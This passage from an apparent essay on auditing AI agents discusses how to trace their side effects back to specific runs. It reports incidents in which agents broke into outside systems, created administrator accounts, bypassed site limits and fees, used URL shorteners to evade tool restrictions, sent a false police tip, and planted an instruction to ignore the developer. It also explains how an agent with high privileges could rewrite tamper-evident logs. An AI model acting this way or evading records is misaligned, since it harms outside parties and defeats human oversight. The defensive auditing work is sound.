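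OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited quotations from the models' raw reasoning to 30 and withheld details about container resets, so readers can't check the estimate that resets removed 3 to 4% of activity. The investigators had to request data from OpenAI and couldn't run the research model themselves. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

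These terms gave OpenAI considerable influence over an investigation of its own conduct. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They write that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They still stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and consider the investigation an excellent precedent.

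The course of the investigation supports both views. OpenAI planned a single two-day visit. If the work had ended there, the investigators would have had a minority of the relevant transcripts and wouldn't have known about the mismatched tool-call records, which they discovered on the third visit. OpenAI invited them back and provided more data, but it could have refused.

### OpenAI's changes to monitoring

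After the incident, OpenAI removed the package server from this research environment. It plans a common standard for monitoring permissions, network traffic and infrastructure changes across research systems, and is adding sensors to the machines that run the agents. These measures should produce records that don't depend on the agent's transcript.

OpenAI is also extending automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and tool use to training and evaluations, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. With hindsight, OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. An alert alone might not have been enough, since staff had already traced the 27 June alert to the right evaluation and let the evaluation continue. Under the new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes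 that a serious alert is false.

Another new tool will let responders find and stop workloads by workload, agent or evaluation type. That would have helped them shut down ExploitGym quickly, but it wouldn't necessarily distinguish one ExploitGym run from another. The plan doesn't mention a separate credential for each run or a stored time for each tool call. Without a run's identity in the server's log, an investigator who found one of the 22 administrator accounts would still have to search the transcripts to learn which agent created it.

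## An audit of an AI developer's own agents: testing how many effects can be traced

OpenAI's investigators could test how well the transcripts accounted for the agents' messages only because the attack had left messages to sample. A developer can test traceability without waiting for an attack. It can have its own agents cause harmless effects, keep a private list of those effects and count how many an investigator can trace.

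### What developers have published

Google DeepMind's plan for monitoring agents inside Google treats them as possible insider threats. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) lists three metrics for this monitoring: coverage (the fraction of agent traffic that monitors review), recall (the fraction of misaligned behaviour they catch) and time to response. A prototype has reviewed a million coding-agent tasks, but the post gives no figure for coverage.

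High coverage wouldn't guarantee that DeepMind could trace side effects, because the monitors review an agent's reasoning, actions and plans. A monitor that read R-17's whole transcript would find the request for the nightly task, but not the page that the task overwrote at 02:00. The responsible person can also be hard to identify. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports DeepMind's head of security as saying that it can become unclear who in the organisation an agent is working for.

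Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used URL-shortening services to avoid limits in its web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Shortened URLs could make Claude's requests harder to trace, since a log might contain the address of the shortening service but not of the site Claude reached.

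Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and left the name and contact fields blank. Claude submitted the tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Philadelphia police dates reported by Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A White House statement quoted by Ghaffary also dates the discovery to late September.

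The delay may mean only that nobody looked at this transcript before September, not that the tip was hard to trace. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, Anthropic's review of transcripts began in July with cybersecurity evaluations that it had intended to run offline, and only later extended to tests on live websites. Anthropic also started from a transcript and traced it to the effect it described, which is easier than tracing an effect back to a run. A police officer who started with the anonymous form would have found nothing in its name or contact fields to identify Anthropic, let alone the run.

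Other incidents have gone undiscovered for days or months. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* gives dates for two incidents at OpenAI, which the company discovered after 10 and 22 days. Anthropic started its review of cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and found incidents from as early as April, about three months before.

These delays affect how long a developer should keep its records. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so it would have deleted one from 18 July by mid-August. Even a retention period longer than every known delay might be too short, because the figures don't include effects that nobody has discovered yet.

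### What to keep for investigators

Ezell and colleagues recommend what developers and deployers of agents should retain and give to investigators on request. Their recommendations cover activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools.

Activity logs can include user prompts and the model's written reasoning. This reasoning can help explain how a planted instruction succeeded, but public incident databases usually leave it out because it may be sensitive.

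System documentation covers information that may be missing from a single run's log, such as how the developer trained the model and how the harness works. In one of their examples, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because the harness doesn't show it all the error messages. An investigator with only the transcript might blame the model. Keeping the harness's version number would also help, since Claude Code has changed how it reports subagents' results between versions.

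Information about an agent's tools can show what the agent was able to do. For instance, if R-17 had no tool that could edit the schedule, an investigator could rule it out as the source of the nightly task.

To find out which agent acted, a developer also needs the records that connect a run to its effects: process IDs with start times, job IDs, delegations and links between sessions.

### Completeness and depth

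Nian and colleagues pair attribution completeness (AC) with *attribution chain depth* (ACD), the average length of the chain that an investigator recovers. For *N* actions, with *d*i as the number of parts recovered for action *i*:

AC = (actions with a fully recovered chain) / *N*

ACD = (*d*1 + *d*2 + … + *d*N) / *N*

Depth counts partial chains, so it can help a developer find where the records stop. Nian and colleagues use it only for diagnosis. Whether a system counts as auditable depends on completeness and several other measures, each with a threshold that the organisation chooses.

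In ordinary use, nobody knows *N*. An action that no log recorded is missing from both the total and the recovered chains, so a developer with poor logs could calculate a high completeness. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with phases of a run, where a missing phase may not have happened or may have gone unrecorded. Planting effects solves the problem for those effects, because the audit team knows how many it planted.

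The paper reports 617 security findings in six prominent open-source projects, which suggests that many agent systems lack basic protections that reliable records need. The researchers also found that checking each action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which supports the claim that better records add little delay. In controlled experiments without conventional logs, they could still recover part of the information about who was responsible. The paper doesn't measure how many effects an AI developer could trace to its own agents.

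### How to plant the effects

Each planted effect can be a small file in a test folder or a request to a server that the audit team owns. The agents should produce these effects using the same harness, credentials and machines they use for ordinary work. The team keeps a sealed list of each effect and the run and tool call that caused it.

The effect's text shouldn't appear in the transcript. If the agent writes "test 31" to a file, an investigator can find the run by searching the transcripts for that text, as the investigators at OpenAI did with the message board. Using a script that generates a random number when it runs prevents this.

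The investigator receives only what a real victim would have, such as a file, a machine and a time, and answers with the chain from the effect back to an agent, or with "unknown". The team should wait 30 or 90 days before presenting some effects to the investigator, to test whether the records last. It should also run several agents with similar commands at once, because matching by time is most likely to fail then.

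For resumed sessions, some summaries should leave out the planted effect. A harder version would include summaries that mislead the next session. According to Mediafax, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model added unrelated instructions to 27 of its own working summaries, including one with an instruction for the next instance to ignore the developer's messages.

Developers already run tests of this general kind on their monitors. Shah and Flynn mention drills, and Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic tried its new detection and blocking tools on the cases in its October post, and that the tools blocked all of them.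 These tests measure whether a monitor notices or stops a bad action, which is a separate skill from tracing an effect that has already happened.

The audit team can only plant effects by routes it has thought of. Before this summer, few teams would have listed messages left on a package server as a route. The team could therefore also pick 100 real files, jobs and scheduled tasks at random and try to trace them. It wouldn't always know the right answers, but it would be a warning if the team couldn't trace a large share of them.

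### An invented test with 100 effects

Suppose a test run, R-50, causes 100 effects over a week. Child processes cause 60 of them, cluster jobs 20, scheduled tasks 10 and resumed sessions 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, each effect needs only one kind of link and each chain has four parts, ending with the program that caused the effect:

| Route | Full chain | Parts that the process tree alone recovers |
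|---|---|---|
| Child process (60) | Researcher, run, shell, program | 4 |
| Cluster job (20) | Researcher, run, job, program | 1 |
| Scheduled task (10) | Researcher, run, schedule line, program | 1 |
| Resumed session (10) | Researcher, run's first session, later session, program | 2 |

With the process tree and the harness's record of who started the run, an investigator can recover at most 60 full chains, so completeness is at most 0.60. Counting back from each effect to the first gap gives an average depth of (240 + 20 + 10 + 20) / 100 = 2.9.

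A laboratory whose records always lead back to the run but never to the researcher would have a depth of 3, slightly better than 2.9, but a completeness of 0. An engineer who only wants to stop R-50 might well prefer those records.

Adding a run tag to cluster jobs raises the maximum from 60 to 80. Labels on files raise it to 90 by connecting the scheduled tasks to the run that wrote them, and links between sessions raise it to 100. These are upper limits, since each kind of record will miss some effects in practice.

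### Why wrong attributions count

A laboratory could get perfect completeness without any of these records by attributing every effect on its machines to R-50. The test therefore needs decoys, which are effects that R-50 didn't cause. Suppose staff and other agents cause another 100 effects on the same machines, and the investigator has to decide which of the 200 R-50 caused. *Precision* is the fraction of the effects attributed to R-50 that it did cause.

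| Records in use | Most they could trace | Traced correctly | Attributed wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process tree | 60 | 57 | 1 | 98% |
| Also run tags on cluster jobs | 80 | 75 | 3 | 96% |
| Also file labels | 90 | 83 | 15 | 85% |
| Also links between sessions | 100 | 90 | 16 | 85% |
| No records, everything attributed to R-50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

In this example, the process tree's one error comes from a reused process number. The cluster tags add two errors because a colleague copied a submission script that still contained R-50's tag. The file labels add 12 because a shared conversion service picked up R-50's label and passed it on, a small-scale case of dependency explosion.

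The file labels add eight correct attributions but more than eight wrong ones. The developer could treat the labels as leads that need checking, or write the run's name in each schedule line instead. If the name identified the same eight effects with no errors, the total would be 90 correct and four wrong, a precision of 96%. Completeness would be the same with either method, so measuring it alone would not show the difference.

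Ten scheduled tasks are too few to measure that route well. If the investigator traces eight of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. It would be better to plant 100 effects by each route and then weight the results by how often the laboratory's agents use it:

AC = *w*1*c*1 + *w*2*c*2 + …

Here *w* is a route's share of real effects and *c* is the fraction traced. The table's figures give a *c* of 95% for child processes, 90% for cluster jobs, 80% for scheduled tasks and 70% for resumed sessions, or 0.90 overall. If a laboratory's agents mostly train models, the shares might be 20%, 60%, 10% and 10%. Completeness would then be 0.88 with all the links, but only 0.19 with the process tree alone, compared with 0.57 for the table's mix of routes. A developer therefore can't simply adopt another company's result.

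Real chains also combine routes. If a resumed session submits a cluster job, an investigator must recover both links, and the chance of doing so is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 if the failures are independent. The audit should include some of these combinations, because single-route results alone would make them look easier to trace than they are.

### Storage and review

A developer might reasonably object that it can't keep and read records of everything its agents do. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found four cases of models reaching the open internet. People would have needed about 4,000 working years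 to read those transcripts at one minute each.

Automatic monitors can do most of this reading, but people still have to check what the monitors flag. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of incidents. At DeepMind, someone had to establish that most flagged events came from agents that had misunderstood a task or were too eager to complete it, rather than from hostile intent.

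The links take far less space to store than full prompts, outputs and file contents. The delegation fields that Mishra and Sharad tested added 247 bytes to each event, so the fields for a billion events would take up about 247 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. A developer could keep the links for years and the full contents for some months, or longer for runs under investigation.

Good links also let an investigator with a damaged file go straight to one run instead of searching millions of transcripts. They don't help with effects that nobody has noticed, so the developer still needs broad monitoring.

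### Employees' privacy

Records of an internal agent are partly records of the employee who uses it, since they can include the employee's questions, the files the agent opened and the hours the employee worked. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how an organisation may collect, keep or redact evidence. Ezell and colleagues also acknowledge that thorough investigation has to be balanced against privacy.

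To protect researchers' privacy, the developer should keep the records that link runs to what they launched separate from the transcripts. An investigator could then learn that R-17 submitted job 5103 without reading the researcher's prompts. Opening the transcript would require a second person's approval, and the system should log that access. The links can still reveal personal information, such as who was working late on a Sunday, because they include a list of runs and times.

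The choice of method also affects privacy. A monitor that follows only an agent's descendants records little of what the employee does by hand. Label propagation is more intrusive because it has to record who opens a labelled file. If the colleague reads R-17's results page, that visit is recorded even though the colleague never used the agent. Giving agents their own accounts would separate their activity from the employee's, which would help with both attribution and privacy.

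I think these precautions usually make link records acceptable, but the case for keeping every employee's full transcripts for years is much weaker.

### Records an agent could alter

An agent with administrator rights may be able to change the evidence against it, and in July some agents gained full control of the virtual machines running their containers. Nian and colleagues rank records by how well they resist this:

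| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | The system only adds entries, and nobody can delete or reorder them |
| 2 | A chain of hashes connects the entries, so changing one breaks the later links |
| 3 | Digital signatures let an outsider check the record without relying on the original system |

At level 2, the fingerprint stored with each entry depends on the entry and on the previous fingerprint:

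*h*i = H(*h*i−1, *e*i)

If an agent edits log entry 40, fingerprint 40 and every later fingerprint change. But an agent that controls the whole machine could recalculate them all. Similarly, if entries are signed, an agent that can reach the signing key could re-sign altered entries. The system therefore needs to send the latest fingerprint to a separate machine at regular intervals. If the interval is ten seconds, the agent can rewrite at most about the last ten seconds of entries without leaving a mismatch.

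None of this prevents an agent from putting a false entry into the record. For example, a kernel monitor can sign an accurate record of a process that carries the wrong tag. The audit should therefore include a few runs in which the agent has high privileges and is told to hide an effect. The team can then count separately how many effects the investigator traces and how many tampering attempts the investigator detects. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records, so many developers would probably do badly at detecting tampering.

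### Whether containment is enough

Some would say that a developer should spend the money on containing its agents, so that there is nothing outside to trace, and there is evidence for this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a search of recent internal evaluations for escapes from sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the evaluations run in Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, the search found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden resources. After the later incidents, Anthropic also restricted live internet access in internal evaluations, which would probably have prevented the false police tip.

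But the same search found sandboxes that staff had misconfigured, and models had used the mistakes, though without compromising outside systems. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the evaluation environment connected to the internet. A developer that believes its agents are contained has little reason to look for their effects elsewhere, so such a mistake can last for months.

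Agents that do useful internal work also need access to some internal systems. R-17 needed the cluster to train its models, and its nightly task damaged a colleague's notes without leaving the laboratory's machines. A stricter sandbox would have to block work the researcher wanted.

If a developer can implement only containment or attribution, it should usually choose containment, because tracing a harmful action doesn't undo it. Containment also makes attribution easier, because fewer routes out of the sandbox mean fewer places to record. A planted effect that turns up outside the sandbox is also a sign that one of the restrictions has failed.
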